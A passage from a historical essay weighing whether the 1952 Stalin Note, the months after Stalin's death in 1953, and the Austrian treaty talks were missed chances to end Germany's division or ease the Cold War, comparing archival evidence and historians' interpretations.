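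Steininger's findings also weaken the strong claim. If Western governments thought Stalin was sincere and still refused, his sincerity would not have produced a settlement. A united Germany in 1952 would have required Stalin to risk free elections and Western governments to accept German neutrality. It is a large departure from the record to suppose that Truman, Acheson, Eden and the French cabinet held different views about what kept Europe safe, whatever historians find in the Moscow archives.

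### The Soviet drafts

In the 1990s historians were able to see how Soviet officials had written the note. Gerhard Wettig used the Foreign Ministry's files in *Stalin and German reunification* (Wettig, 1994). Wilfried Loth later published a selection of the drafts in Zarusky's *Die Stalin-Note vom 10. März 1952* (2002), alongside essays by Graml and Wettig that disputed his reading of them. The preparation took about a year:

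- February 1951: Mikhail Gribanov, the head of the ministry department that dealt with Germany, raises the subject of a peace treaty with Gromyko, now deputy foreign minister.
- August 1951: Gribanov proposes a programme of action, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, takes it up at the end of the month.
- September 1951: Officials write a first draft of the treaty terms. On Moscow's plan, the East German parliament appeals to West Germany for talks on elections.
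- January and February 1952: Gromyko sends Stalin a package of documents, and officials revise it after the Politburo has discussed it. East Germany publicly asks the four powers for a treaty.
- 8 March 1952: The Politburo approves the final text. The East German president, Wilhelm Pieck, learns of it the next day.

The terms became more generous during drafting. The first draft allowed Germany to produce arms in one paragraph and forbade it in another. Molotov, who had ceased to be foreign minister in 1949 but still supervised foreign policy, pushed for flexibility. He wanted the terms to leave out the "achievements" of East Germany, meaning the social changes the communists had made there.

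Loth takes this as evidence that Stalin wanted the peace treaty and neutral Germany the note offered, because they would keep West German troops out of the Western alliance. Wettig sees officials hiding extreme aims behind attractive wording. The changes fit either view, since propaganda meant to win over West Germans needs good terms as much as an offer does. Papers that only a negotiator would need, such as fallback positions or a plan for withdrawing from East Germany, would be better evidence, but neither side has based its case on any. One change points away from negotiation, since the January draft would have given the four powers three months to agree on a treaty text, while the final note said only "in the nearest future".

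Loth and Wettig also read Moscow's message to its Polish and Czechoslovak allies differently. The message said the campaign aimed to create a united, democratic and peace-loving German state, and also a broader movement of the German people for peace and against war. Loth stresses the first aim and criticizes Wettig for relying only on the second. But a Soviet official might well have spoken of unity to the Polish government whether or not Moscow wanted it, so the first phrase proves little by itself.

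Peter Ruggenthaler's edition of Soviet leadership papers, *Stalins großer Bluff* (Ruggenthaler, 2007), strengthened the case that the note was propaganda. According to Steininger's account of the book, Walter Ulbricht, the East German party leader, had suggested that Moscow propose a neutral Germany in order to expose the "American warmongers" and hinder rearmament. Andrei Vyshinsky, the foreign minister, adopted the idea once he was convinced that the Western powers would reject neutrality. He had good reason to think so, because Soviet agents were well placed in the French foreign ministry and fairly well placed in the British one. Gromyko then explained that the initiative would further "complicate" the position of the three powers and the Bonn government.

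Ruggenthaler regards Gromyko's phrase as the decisive finding. Steininger objects that it is half a sentence, and that the note would have complicated matters for the West whether or not Stalin meant it. Steininger is right about the phrase, but the intelligence reports are harder to dismiss. If Stalin knew that Western governments would refuse, he can hardly have expected the note to lead directly to a treaty. Loth's reading is tenable only if Stalin hoped that West German voters would force their government, and then the Western powers, to give way.

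### Semyonov's story

The most quoted evidence about Stalin's intentions is a secondhand anecdote. Vladimir Semyonov, the political adviser to the Soviet occupation authorities in Germany, presented the draft note to Stalin. Probably in the late 1960s or early 1970s, he described the meeting to a younger colleague, Yuli Kvitsinsky, who wrote it down in a 1995 afterword to Semyonov's memoirs. In this account, Stalin asked whether Semyonov could guarantee that the West would reject the proposals, and approved the note only after Semyonov said yes.

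Taken at face value, this nearly settles the matter, since Stalin would not have asked for a guarantee that the West would refuse a deal he wanted. Kvitsinsky also reports, in a part of the story that Steininger draws attention to, that many members of the Politburo thought the initiative too risky, and that Stalin warned he would hold the guilty to account if it failed. The warning makes most sense if "failure" meant that the West might accept. But the Politburo members' fear also implies that they believed the note might commit them to something, since a pure bluff would have frightened them less.

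The story reached print more than forty years after the event, through two people, and nobody has been able to match it to a particular Politburo meeting. Semyonov's own accounts are inconsistent. In his memoirs, which Loth can cite, he treated the notes as part of a lasting effort not to lose sight of German unity. In his diary, which the sceptics can cite, he boasted that few people in the ministry had done as much as he had to create East Germany, and that he had done it "under the flag of German unity". The diary seems more reliable because Semyonov had less reason to make his motives look better there, but it concerns his career as a whole and does not mention the note.

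### Stalin's talks with the East German leaders

Pieck, Ulbricht and the prime minister, Otto Grotewohl, came to Moscow three weeks after the note and met Stalin on 1 and 7 April. Two records of the second conversation exist. Semyonov took the Soviet minutes, which Bonwetsch and Kudryashov published in full, and Pieck made his own jottings, *Notes by Wilhelm Pieck on the discussion with Stalin* (Pieck, 1952).

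At the first meeting Pieck, East Germany's president, asked whether a four-power conference would take place and what would come of it, so even he did not know how seriously to take the note. Stalin put off answering and turned to armed forces, urging the East Germans to build thirty divisions instead of the twenty-four they had planned. Grotewohl wanted to wait and see what happened in West Germany, but Stalin told them to press ahead and said the Germans should stop being "vegetarians". Pieck wrote down that the pacifist period was over.

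On 7 April, according to the minutes, Stalin answered that whatever the Soviets proposed on Germany, the Western powers would reject it and stay in West Germany, so it would be a mistake to expect a compromise. He said West Germany was becoming a separate state, and the East Germans must therefore organise their own and treat the line between the two as a "dangerous" border. Grotewohl asked whether his government should then change its official position on unity. Stalin said no, because propaganda for unity remained a weapon in their hands, and Moscow would go on making proposals to expose the Americans.

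Pieck's notes agree with Semyonov's minutes on the main points. They contain the phrases "no compromises" and "Demarcation line dangerous borders", and end with the instruction to "agitate further" about unity and a peace treaty. Semyonov was also the source of the guarantee story, so it matters that Pieck's notes confirm the conversation independently of him.

Pieck's notes and the minutes differ in one respect. The notes begin "up to now all proposals rejected", which sounds like a conclusion from recent events, while in the minutes Stalin says that the West would reject any proposal, which sounds like a settled belief. Loth prefers the first reading. He argues that Stalin hoped for a treaty until the Western reply of 25 March, and turned to building up East Germany because that reply disappointed him. The German historian Jochen Laufer, in Zarusky's 2006 collection, prefers the second.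 He argues that Stalin's view rested on years of dealing with the Western powers, and that the note served to protect East Germany, so Moscow needed a Western refusal.

The dates do not show which interpretation is right, because both meetings took place after the Western reply. Ruggenthaler tried to solve this problem by showing that the East Germans had already proposed an army and the "building of socialism" before 25 March. Steininger answers that they may have done so only out of fear. Pieck had learned of the note on 9 March, and Western acceptance would probably have ended his party's rule, so its leaders had good reason to quickly make changes that would be hard to reverse. That explains the East Germans' conduct well enough, but not why Stalin approved their plans so readily a week after the reply.

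Bonwetsch and Kudryashov warn against treating the remarks of 7 April as Stalin's real opinion, because he habitually deceived his own associates. Two days later Moscow sent the note that gave ground on elections, and the minutes do not record him mentioning it to his guests. They also describe how uncertain Soviet policy remained that summer. In early July officials drafted a reply advising the East German party not to proclaim the building of socialism, because that would narrow support for unity. The final reply, a few days later, dropped this advice but still asked the party not to call East Germany a "people's democracy", the term for the other Soviet-allied states. The officials said this request was tactical, but the trouble they took over it may suggest that they wanted unity for more than tactical reasons.

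### What each side must explain away

Loth has the harder case to make, because he must treat the guarantee story as unreliable, attribute Stalin's remarks in the minutes of 7 April to disappointment, and give Gromyko's phrase and the intelligence reports less weight than they seem to deserve. He must also explain why Soviet officials kept refusing contact with the West German opposition, including the leaders of the Social Democrats. If the Soviet government hoped public pressure would change Adenauer's mind, it might have been expected to talk to the people applying that pressure.

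Wettig, Graml and Ruggenthaler also have to explain why Stalin's colleagues thought the note risky, why Moscow moved towards the Western position on elections two days after Stalin had told his allies that compromise was hopeless, and why he told them so little. Wettig and Ruggenthaler must also explain the refusal to meet the opposition, which was an odd way to campaign for West German opinion. This is less of a problem for Graml, who thinks Stalin aimed the propaganda mainly at his own sphere of influence. The usual answer to the other questions is that a bluff has to look convincing and that dictators keep secrets from their clients. Both points are plausible, but an argument that can treat a concession as proof of cunning needs independent support, which here comes mainly from Semyonov and the April talks.

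Filitov doubts a premise that Loth and Wettig share, that the prospect of West German divisions worried Stalin. He found that Soviet officials' figures for West Germany's police and paramilitary forces in 1950 dropped from 733,000 to 190,000 within five months, and that someone had corrected one estimate to match the newspaper *Pravda*. A Soviet assessment of March 1951 described the European army as unrealistic, and in September 1952 Stalin discussed West German forces quite calmly with the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. Most of these papers date from before the treaties were close to completion, so they give only limited support to Filitov's argument about 1952.

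Filitov argues that Stalin aimed the note largely at his allies. East German diplomats had begun asking Moscow for the right to issue visas and for the return of German scientists and works of art, and in Filitov's view the threat of a deal made without them would keep them obedient. Wettig replies that the Kremlin had no reason by 1952 to fear independent action by its satellites, and Bonwetsch has called the theory far from proven. It accounts for the secrecy towards Pieck, but no document records a Soviet leader giving this as the note's purpose.

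### Where historians now stand

Most historians now share Adenauer's view that Stalin meant to blame the West for the division of Germany, and a handful still speak of a missed opportunity, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's summary, *A missed chance for reunification?* The summary matches the balance of opinion among specialists, though it is not a survey. Ruud van Dijk, who set out the alternatives in *The 1952 Stalin Note Debate* (van Dijk), is also a sceptic. Ruggenthaler's publisher announced in 2007 that his documents had settled the dispute, but his own later article, *The 1952 Stalin note on German unification* (Ruggenthaler, 2011), is subtitled "the ongoing debate".

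The largest recent addition is *Die UdSSR und die beiden deutschen Staaten* (Laufer and Sabrow, 2023), an edition of German and Russian documents from 1949 to Stalin's death, most of them previously unpublished. Its main contribution is a long run of Soviet records of conversations with East German leaders, including some meetings that historians had known only from Pieck's notes, which often leave out who proposed what. The records show that Moscow made many decisions once credited to the East Germans and closely supervised how the East Germans carried them out. This weakens the idea that Ulbricht pushed Stalin into dividing Germany.

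The foreword partly supports both camps. It describes the note as an attempt to shift responsibility for the division onto the West, but also says that Moscow had hoped, well after 1949, to loosen West Germany's ties to the Western powers. On this view, Stalin's interest in the whole of Germany was real for a time but had faded by the time he sent the note. The remaining disagreement with Loth is about when it faded, a difference of months.

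A document that settles the debate over the Stalin Note may exist, but Laufer and Sabrow could not establish whether the Russian archives hold further records of these conversations. The records they obtained have limits because interpreters usually wrote them up afterwards, and only with Soviet consent. Laufer died in 2016, the leading Russian editor withdrew, and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended the climate of cooperation that had made the edition possible.

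### Whether the West should have tested the offer

Western leaders in 1952 had none of these Soviet papers, so the sceptics' success does not refute Schumacher's argument. He asked only that the West probe Soviet intentions, and such a probe nearly took place. After the second Soviet note, Acheson concluded that exchanging letters would not reveal what Moscow wanted. He planned to propose four-power talks because he thought that if the Soviets were really prepared to open the eastern zone, the West should make them show it. Officials had tentatively chosen November 1952 for all-German elections and prepared questions meant to make Stalin uncomfortable.

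McCloy put the plan to Adenauer, who thought about it for "half the night" and advised against it on 3 May. The Americans then modified the proposal in talks with the British and French, and no meeting took place. This counterfactual therefore requires a small change to events, because the American secretary of state already wanted the meeting and Adenauer's advice did much to stop it.

Adenauer's reasons deserve to be taken seriously. He doubted that his cabinet would let him sign the treaties before a conference had shown whether the Soviets were sincere. He also feared that Moscow would concede just enough on elections to justify long negotiations, during which the public would focus on the concession and forget the other terms. In 1951 the four powers' deputies had met for months at the Palais Rose in Paris without even agreeing on an agenda for their foreign ministers. Talks to test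 Soviet sincerity might never have produced a clear result, and the plan for a European army could have collapsed in the meantime.

Hindsight distorts judgments of this risk in both directions. The French parliament rejected the European Defence Community in 1954 and West Germany joined NATO the next year anyway, so a delay looks less harmful now than it did then. Germany also united inside the Western alliance in 1990, which makes Adenauer's confidence look like foresight, although he could not have known that unity would take thirty-eight years or how it would happen.

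The date of a test also matters. By May or June, the Soviet government was already arming East Germany and preparing to close its border. A Soviet refusal at a conference then would have shown the West what Stalin wanted in May, but Loth could still argue that he had wanted something else in March. Filitov calls the failure to negotiate a cardinal error for a different reason. He thinks no progress was possible under Stalin, but that talks already under way could have been useful to his successors. Nobody in the West could have planned on Stalin dying the following March, so this argument relies on hindsight.

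The best case for testing the Soviet offer is narrower, because Acheson's meeting would have dealt only with free elections. The West had itself demanded these, so it could have asked who would supervise the vote and whether all parties could campaign in the East. Refusing to meet also carried a risk. McCloy had warned in March that if the West seemed to rule out unity, the Soviet proposals would gain an appeal they did not yet have. Adenauer suggested sending Moscow a list of written questions instead, but McCloy thought this would look "too much like fencing". The same day, McCloy asked Ernst Reuter, the mayor of West Berlin, about the American plan. They did not discuss all the risks, but Reuter said that on balance he would favour a meeting.

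## The months after Stalin's death in 1953

Filitov thinks that nobody could have made progress on Germany while Stalin lived, which leaves the question of what his successors might have done. They took over on 5 March 1953 and quickly changed Soviet foreign policy. Roberts (2008) recounts in *A Chance for Peace?* that Moscow restored relations with Israel, dropped its claims to Turkish territory, exchanged ambassadors with Yugoslavia and broke the deadlock in the Korean armistice talks.

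- 5 March: Stalin dies. Georgii Malenkov becomes premier, Molotov returns as foreign minister, Beria controls the police, and Khrushchev moves to the party's central office.
- 9 and 15 March: Malenkov speaks of peaceful coexistence at the funeral, then tells the Soviet parliament that agreement could settle any dispute, including those with the United States.
- 16 April: Eisenhower gives his "Chance for Peace" speech. He asks Moscow for proof of good faith, such as an armistice in Korea, a treaty for Austria and free elections in Germany, and says he is ready to limit arms.
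- 25 April: *Pravda* replies in a long front-page article.
- 11 May: Churchill calls for a summit.
- 2 to 4 June: Soviet leaders order visiting East German leaders to soften their policies. East Germany announces this "new course" on 11 June.
- 16 and 17 June: Strikes in East Berlin grow into a rising across East Germany, and Soviet troops put it down.
- 26 June: Beria's colleagues arrest him. They denounce him at a meeting of the party's Central Committee from 2 to 7 July.
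- 15 July: The Western powers propose a foreign ministers' conference on Germany.
- 27 July: The armistice in Korea takes effect.

People who speak of a missed opportunity in these months may mean that leaders could have held a summit, that Germany could have been unified, or that the arms race could have slowed. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

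### Whether a summit could have met

The Soviet response was somewhat encouraging. Roberts found the drafts of *Pravda*'s reply to Eisenhower. Two journalists wrote it, Molotov corrected it, and the members of the Presidium (the new name for the Politburo) commented on it, so it amounts to the new leaders' first joint statement on foreign policy. The reply rebutted Eisenhower's criticisms, but in milder language than Stalin's government had used, and stressed that the leaders were ready to negotiate. On 24 May *Pravda* also answered Churchill in a generally positive tone, but complained that he had ignored the wartime agreements on a united Germany. The West never sent an invitation, so these articles are the closest there is to evidence of how the Soviet leaders would have responded, and they suggest that the leaders would have come.

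Eisenhower had two reasons not to accept Churchill's idea of meeting the Soviet leaders, and a believable counterfactual in which he agrees has to remove both. He wanted Soviet deeds before any meeting. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also suspected that Moscow had softened its tone to stall the planned European army, which the French parliament had yet to approve.

Adenauer was also worried. According to Roberts, Soviet analysts thought that a Western idea of guaranteeing Soviet security by accepting the 1945 frontiers came from Churchill's speech. Accepting them would have confirmed Germany's loss of its eastern lands. A German record shows that Adenauer met Churchill in London four days after the speech (Projekt „17. Juni 1953“'s *Gespräch des Bundeskanzlers Adenauer mit Premierminister Churchill in London* (1953)). On 5 June The Spectator's *An Offensive in Germany* (1953)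 called him "a worried man" who faced an election, paralysis in Paris over the army and a new campaign for German unity from the Soviet zone.

Churchill did little to reassure his allies. Stanke, summarising Larres, says Churchill often bypassed the Foreign Office, neglected details and was unclear about how a summit could end the Cold War.

There was also very little time to arrange a summit. On 10 May 1955 the Western powers invited Moscow to one, and the leaders met sixty-nine days later, on 18 July. If Eisenhower had agreed to a summit on the day of Churchill's speech and the preparations had taken as long, it would have opened on 19 July 1953, a month after the East German rising and three weeks after Beria's arrest. Churchill would probably have missed it, because he had a stroke on 23 June.

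A meeting in the autumn of 1953 is still plausible, but it is harder to say what it would have achieved. In Larres's view, the leaders who met at Geneva in 1955 informally accepted the existing division of Europe. Geneva is an imperfect comparison for 1953 because West Germany had joined NATO two months before the Geneva meeting, but Churchill had no worked-out settlement to offer in 1953.

### What the Soviet leaders wanted on Germany

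In an order of 2 June, which appears in translation as the Wilson Center's *USSR Council of Ministers Order* (1953), the Soviet government counted 447,000 people who had fled East Germany for West Germany between January 1951 and April 1953. More than 120,000 of them had left in the last four months, at more than twice the earlier monthly rate. The Soviet leaders blamed the "forced construction of socialism", a drive for heavy industry and collective farming that East Germany had begun in July 1952 with Moscow's approval. They told the East Germans to stop forcing farmers into cooperatives, to tolerate small private businesses and to leave the churches alone. They wrote that the "main task" was now to unify Germany on a democratic and peace-loving basis.

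Some historians believe that Beria wanted to go much further and give up East Germany altogether. Window on Eurasia (2020), a blog, summarises an article by the Moscow historian Khavkin, who writes that Beria had been working towards a single, neutral Germany since a talk with Stalin in March 1952. In Khavkin's account, the leadership adopted the main points of Beria's draft resolution on 28 May 1953. If this is right, Beria's arrest a month later may have removed Moscow's best advocate of German unity.

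Most of the evidence for Beria's plan comes from the men who arrested him. The *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria's Views* (1953), in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, records their speeches at the July meeting. Khrushchev said that Beria would have handed 18 million Germans to the American imperialists. Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, said that Beria had threatened to remove ministers who opposed him. Molotov said that Beria's draft called the "course for building socialism" in East Germany incorrect, and that he had changed it to say that only the *rapid* building of socialism was a mistake. Beria protested that he meant only "at the present time", Molotov said, and then everyone agreed to the change.

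The speakers needed to justify an illegal arrest and explain a revolt that had just embarrassed them, so they had reason to exaggerate. Beria could not reply to the Central Committee because he was being held in a military bunker. Some quarrel over Germany did take place. In *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, Joseph Torigian quotes a letter Beria wrote from prison, in which he admitted to "unacceptable rudeness and insolence" towards Khrushchev and Bulganin during the discussion. But he did not admit to a separate policy. Under interrogation on 11 July he said that his position had been the same as the Presidium's, though he too had reason to lie.

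Mark Kramer's research has done much to weaken the story. The Journal of Cold War Studies' *The Cold War after Stalin's Death* credits three articles he published in 1999 with showing how quickly and dramatically Soviet foreign policy changed after Stalin died. Torigian quotes Kramer's finding that Beria's positions on particular issues had "little, if anything, to do with the effort to eliminate him". Kramer attributes the struggle's intensity mainly to personal ambition. Filitov, who also studied the new documents, thinks that Beria and Molotov had held similar views on Germany and calls Molotov's July speech a "180-degree turn".

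It helps to separate what the four men wrote or approved before the arrest from what they said when Beria's guilt was already official.

| Leader | Evidence from before the arrest | Evidence from afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beria | Helped to draft the order of 2 June | His colleagues' charge that he wanted a neutral, capitalist Germany, and his denial |
| Malenkov | A prepared speech accepting a capitalist united Germany | Attacked Beria in July 1953, and in 1955 confessed to an error of his own on Germany |
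| Molotov | His ministry's proposals of April and May for a provisional all-German government | Attacked Beria in July 1953, then went on proposing German unity for two years |
| Khrushchev | None of his own among the papers Roberts describes | Ridiculed a neutral Germany in July 1953 and opposed a deal in 1955 |

*Speech by Georgii M. Malenkov to a visiting government delegation* (Malenkov, 1953) is the most striking of these papers. It was for the East German leaders who came to Moscow on 2 June. Malenkov warned them that two separate Germanies meant a third world war, and that Germany could unite only as a "bourgeois-democratic republic", the communist term for a capitalist democracy. He also denied that Moscow's talk of unity was propaganda. Fourteen months earlier, Stalin had told the same leadership that compromise was hopeless and that propaganda for unity was a weapon.

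Roberts, in *Malenkov on the German Question, 2 June 1953*, explains, however, that the typescript of the speech has no date or title, and that the only notes of the meeting are too sketchy to confirm that Malenkov delivered it. Its pages were scattered among the drafts of his July report against Beria, which makes it more likely that the speech is genuine, because a forger would hardly have put them there. In the report, Malenkov reused the speech's passages on the refugees and the weakness of East Germany but left out the case for putting unity first.

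Malenkov may still have meant it chiefly to frighten the East Germans into dropping an unpopular programme. He also told them to improve their relations with the West German Social Democrats, who might defeat Adenauer in the September election. In 1955, when his rivals removed him as premier and accused him of supporting Beria over Germany, he said he had considered the question "only from the tactical point of view". He was defending himself, but a tactical motive fits what he wrote about the election.

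If Beria had no separate plan, his fall did not end a unique chance, but several Soviet leaders may have been ready to discuss German unity. Roberts bases his argument that the opportunity lasted until 1955 on this wider readiness.

### Whether Moscow would have given up East Germany

Talk of a democratic and peace-loving Germany committed the Soviet leaders to very little. In 1978, long before the archives opened, Victor Baras argued in *Stalin's German Policy After Stalin* that they would have avoided any real commitment. According to Baras, the Soviet terms of 1952 required the West to shelve the European army and then accept East German officials as equal partners before any elections or withdrawal of troops. Moscow could therefore gain these concessions and still stop the process, because Soviet troops kept the East German government in power until they left.

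On 28 April 1953 four Soviet officials, including Semyonov, proposed a different order to Molotov, in which all occupation troops would leave as soon as the two German states had formed a provisional government. By Baras's own reasoning, the Soviet commitment would then have become irrevocable near the start of the process instead of at its end. Nobody in the West learned of this proposal at the time. In its note on Germany of 15 August, the Soviet government asked for a provisional government but left out the early withdrawal, presumably, as Roberts thinks, because of the June rising.

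The officials gave mostly tactical reasons. They wanted to undermine the Western demand that elections come first and to win over German opinion. Semyonov did write that national reunification was the "crux" of the German question (Semyonov (1953), in *Memorandum from Vladimir Semyonov to Vyacheslav Molotov*), so he may have wanted reunification as well as a tactical advantage. On 4 June Moscow told its envoy in Switzerland, in a secret telegram, that it still sought a single German state and saw no contradiction in also demanding equal standing for East Germany in international organisations (the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Telegram No. 1448 to the USSR Envoy in Switzerland F. F. Molochkov* (1953)). Moscow would have had less need to raise East Germany's standing if it had expected the state to disappear soon.

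East Germany was also valuable to the Soviet Union for its uranium. Avraamii Zavenyagin, a senior official in the Soviet atomic programme, told the July meeting that it produced perhaps as much uranium as the Americans had. He was attacking Beria and may have exaggerated, but Beria had directed the atomic programme and knew how much it depended on East German mines. Anyone who believes Beria planned to accept a neutral Germany has to suppose he thought it was worth losing those mines.

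### The rising of 17 June

A Soviet internal report put the number of strikers in East Germany in June at about 450,000 and the number of demonstrators at over 330,000. In the usual account, the rising ended Soviet interest in a united Germany. In a memorandum of 23 June, published by the Wilson Center (1953), the Soviet party leadership promised its East German counterparts help with supplies and urged them to end the confusion in their ranks. In August Moscow agreed to end reparations and cancel East Germany's debts.

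Baras argued that Germany would probably not have united even without the rising, because the obstacles lay in Soviet policy and in the situation in Europe. He saw the failure as overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each enough alone to produce it. Roberts also thinks the rising was not decisive, but because Molotov's ministry returned to its proposals within weeks and the Soviet government went on proposing unity. He thinks there was still a chance of unification after the rising, whereas Baras thinks there was little chance even before it.

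The rising also creates a problem of cotenability. The new course made a Soviet offer on unity more credible, since a less communist East Germany would be easier to merge with the West. But many East Germans took the new course as a sign that their government was weak, and rumours of reunification raised their hopes further. A counterfactual that keeps the new course and removes the revolt must therefore explain why people stayed quiet. One fairly small change could be that the East German government dropped its higher work quotas, which it had left in force while making concessions to farmers and shopkeepers. The protests might then have stayed smaller, but they might also have broken out later, once East Germans saw that Moscow was negotiating over the government's future.

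### Whether a divided leadership could have kept a bargain

Khrushchev told the July meeting that treaties were worth something only when cannons stood behind them. He said this while attacking Beria, but he also opposed giving up East Germany in the years that followed. A Western government that signed an agreement in 1953 would have been relying on men who soon lost their positions. Beria's colleagues had him shot that December and removed Malenkov as premier early in 1955.

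Kramer's findings further weaken the missed-opportunity claim. If the leaders fought mainly over power, a generous Western offer would not have stopped the fight, and any leader who signed a German settlement would have given his rivals something to accuse him of. Malenkov's colleagues, for example, were still attacking him over Germany eighteen months after Beria's arrest.

Despite their divisions, the Soviet leaders could keep some agreements. They helped end the fighting in Korea, where the armistice held, and in 1955 they signed the treaty on Austria and withdrew their troops. But neither agreement required them to give up a communist state, as accepting a united, capitalist Germany would have.

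### What the West would have accepted

Western governments still insisted on their 1952 terms. Baras observes that these favoured the West so obviously that nobody could have expected Moscow to agree. A neutral Germany would also have ended the plan for a European army. The lower house of the West German parliament had approved the treaty to create it on 19 March 1953 and the upper house on 15 May, so Adenauer would have had to abandon a policy that had just succeeded. In September he won the election with a larger majority, and the communist vote collapsed.

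The West did test the Soviet position, though late and below the level of heads of government. The invitation of 15 July 1953 led to a foreign ministers' conference in Berlin from 25 January to 18 February 1954. After 27 public sessions, the ministers had agreed to hold another conference, on Indochina and Korea, but had settled nothing on Germany. Molotov's private draft instructions for his delegation, dated 3 January, help explain why. They list four aims, the first being to exploit differences among the Western powers in order to stop West German rearmament and the European army, and the last to discuss a German peace treaty. Because he wrote them for his colleagues rather than foreign readers, they are good evidence of his priorities by then. They are weaker evidence of his priorities in May 1953, before the East German uprising and Beria's arrest.

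The weak claim is more convincing for a smaller step than a summit. In late May an American or British ambassador could have asked Molotov privately whether Moscow would accept free elections and, if so, when its troops would leave. Asking would have carried little risk and might have brought the April proposal for early withdrawal into the open, though it would not necessarily have led to an agreement. Washington had reason enough to refuse one, since American troops would have had to withdraw across the Atlantic and Soviet troops only as far as Poland.

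### Whether the arms race could have slowed

The claim about the arms race has the least evidence. Eisenhower's speech included limits on armed forces and international control of atomic energy under inspection, and the Soviet leaders favoured disarmament in general terms. Malenkov had called for a ban on atomic weapons at the party congress of October 1952. Roberts adds that an earlier draft of Malenkov's speech contained a fifty-year non-aggression pact among the great powers and an international peace conference, which Stalin cut. The draft is useful evidence about the people around Malenkov because it predates the succession struggle. In April 1953 Vyshinsky again proposed a pact among the five great powers, but he had first suggested it in 1949.

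None of these proposals solved the problem of inspection, over which the 1946 talks had failed. Moscow also had a strong reason to avoid a freeze. The United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. An agreement to stop testing that spring would have left the Americans with a weapon that Soviet scientists were months from matching. Stimson's offer would have had a similar effect in 1945.

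The atomic programme was also a source of political power in Moscow. Pavel Sudoplatov, who worked closely with Beria, thought Beria's colleagues removed him mainly because of the prestige he had gained from the programme. Sudoplatov's memoirs are partisan, and other evidence suggests that the colleagues' fear of the police mattered more. But if Sudoplatov was even partly right, no Soviet leader had much incentive to propose halting the programme.

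Easing tension over Germany or Korea might still have slowed weapons spending indirectly. But leaders would first have had to hold a summit and reach an agreement that lasted, and the evidence for each step is doubtful.

### Why historians disagree

Isaac Deutscher, a biographer of Stalin, wrote about Beria's fall in the year it happened. He thought personal rivalry was secondary and looked for "the conflict of principles and policies" behind it (Deutscher 1953). If the conflict was about policy, a good Western offer might have strengthened those who wanted a settlement. Kramer's finding that ambition mattered more than policy makes this much less likely.

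Kramer also introduced *The Cold War after Stalin's Death* (2006), a collection edited by Klaus Larres and Kenneth Osgood and partly inspired by his articles. The editors asked whether an East-West settlement in 1953 could have made the Cold War much less intense. The title of Kramer's introduction, as listed by the bookseller BookCurl, gives three possible answers: "A Lost Opportunity, a Turning Point, or More of the Same?" Roberts cites the book, especially the introduction, for the consensus that Stalin's death improved the prospects for détente (a lasting reduction of tension between hostile powers), but that any chance to end the Cold War was fleeting at best.

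Larres reached a similar verdict in his own book on Churchill, calling the opportunity "always slim at best" because the allies showed little interest, West German rearmament was close and the June riots left the Kremlin in no position to negotiate. Leffler also doubts that the leaders could have united Germany. In a passage that Roberts quotes, he argues that the attacks on Beria revealed how past experience, ideology and the distribution of power all worked against an agreement. According to a review in The Spectator, Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet policy, blames the Cold War on Washington's choice to create a liberal order across the world. His claim concerns the origins of the Cold War rather than 1953, but it gives American choices a larger part than Leffler's account of Germany does.

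Roberts and Leffler disagree most clearly over whether the Soviet leaders' commitment to East Germany was already fixed or could still change in response to a Western offer. Leffler treats it as the product of lasting conditions, above all the memory of two wars with Germany. Roberts thinks that it depended on the contest between Molotov and Khrushchev, and that a more flexible Western response to Soviet proposals for European security might have helped Molotov.

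Roberts's own evidence includes something close to a test of this premise. In the autumn of 1955, the Western powers offered security arrangements for the whole of Europe in return for all-German elections. Molotov tried to find a way forward, but Khrushchev, backed by the rest of the leadership, blocked any such deal. Roberts can reply that by then West Germany was in NATO and Khrushchev was stronger than he had been in 1953. Still, Malenkov's speech is the only document from 1953 in which one of the four leaders explicitly accepted that a united Germany would be capitalist, and he had lost the premiership before the West made its offer.

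## The Austrian State Treaty of 1955, a chance that was taken

In April 1955, two months after Malenkov lost the premiership, the Soviet leaders agreed to withdraw their troops from Austria after ten years of occupation. Austria is the only one of the five cases that ended in agreement, and the other four are hard to interpret without it.

Someone who studies only failures cannot tell which signs of willingness mean anything. Suppose that friendly speeches came before eight out of ten successful negotiations, and also before eight out of ten failed ones. A friendly speech would then be no evidence that a negotiation will succeed. If such speeches came before only two of the ten failures, hearing one would multiply the odds of success by four. These numbers are invented, but historians need to study successes as well as failures to find out which case is closer to the truth. Larson (1987),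 in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, pointed out that scholars had written much about crises the superpowers managed and little about confrontations they avoided.

Historians cannot calculate frequencies like these from one success. But they can compare three attempts to settle the Austrian question, because talks came close to agreement in 1949 and failed again in 1954 before they succeeded in 1955.

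### Ten years of talks

The four victorious powers occupied Austria in 1945, but unlike Germany, it kept a single elected government for all the zones. In the east, the Soviet authorities seized former German property, including oil wells and a Danube shipping company. Negotiations on a state treaty to end the occupation began in earnest in 1947. Barker writes in *The Austrian State Treaty and Austrian Neutrality* that they wasted "more man-hours of sheer boredom" than any other East-West talks of the period. She thinks both sides delayed for reasons beyond Austria, and that the Soviet Union did so more often.

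Western governments caused part of the early delay. Knight, who studied British policy in Austria, finds that the talks of 1947 and 1948 failed largely because a treaty seemed bound to leave a Soviet economic enclave in the country, which the West considered too dangerous. By 1949 the British and the Austrians wanted a treaty even with economic concessions to Moscow.

The West was ready to compromise by November 1949, but by then Moscow was not. On 24 October the Politburo had sent Vyshinsky new instructions on Austria. Stourzh (2007), in *The Austrian State Treaty and the International Decision Making Process in 1955*, describes the Soviet tactic as staying formally ready to talk while refusing to move on substance. In January 1950 the Politburo let the negotiators meet again but gave them no room to negotiate. The dates don't show that Stalin would have signed in September, though they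 make it look as if the chance was lost by weeks. Historians are still unsure why he blocked the treaty. Stourzh points to Moscow's quarrel with Yugoslavia and to Trieste, the port that Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, which Soviet negotiators tied to the treaty from May 1950. Mueller (2011), in *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?*, adds that the occupation of Austria gave Moscow a right to keep troops in Hungary to guard its supply lines.

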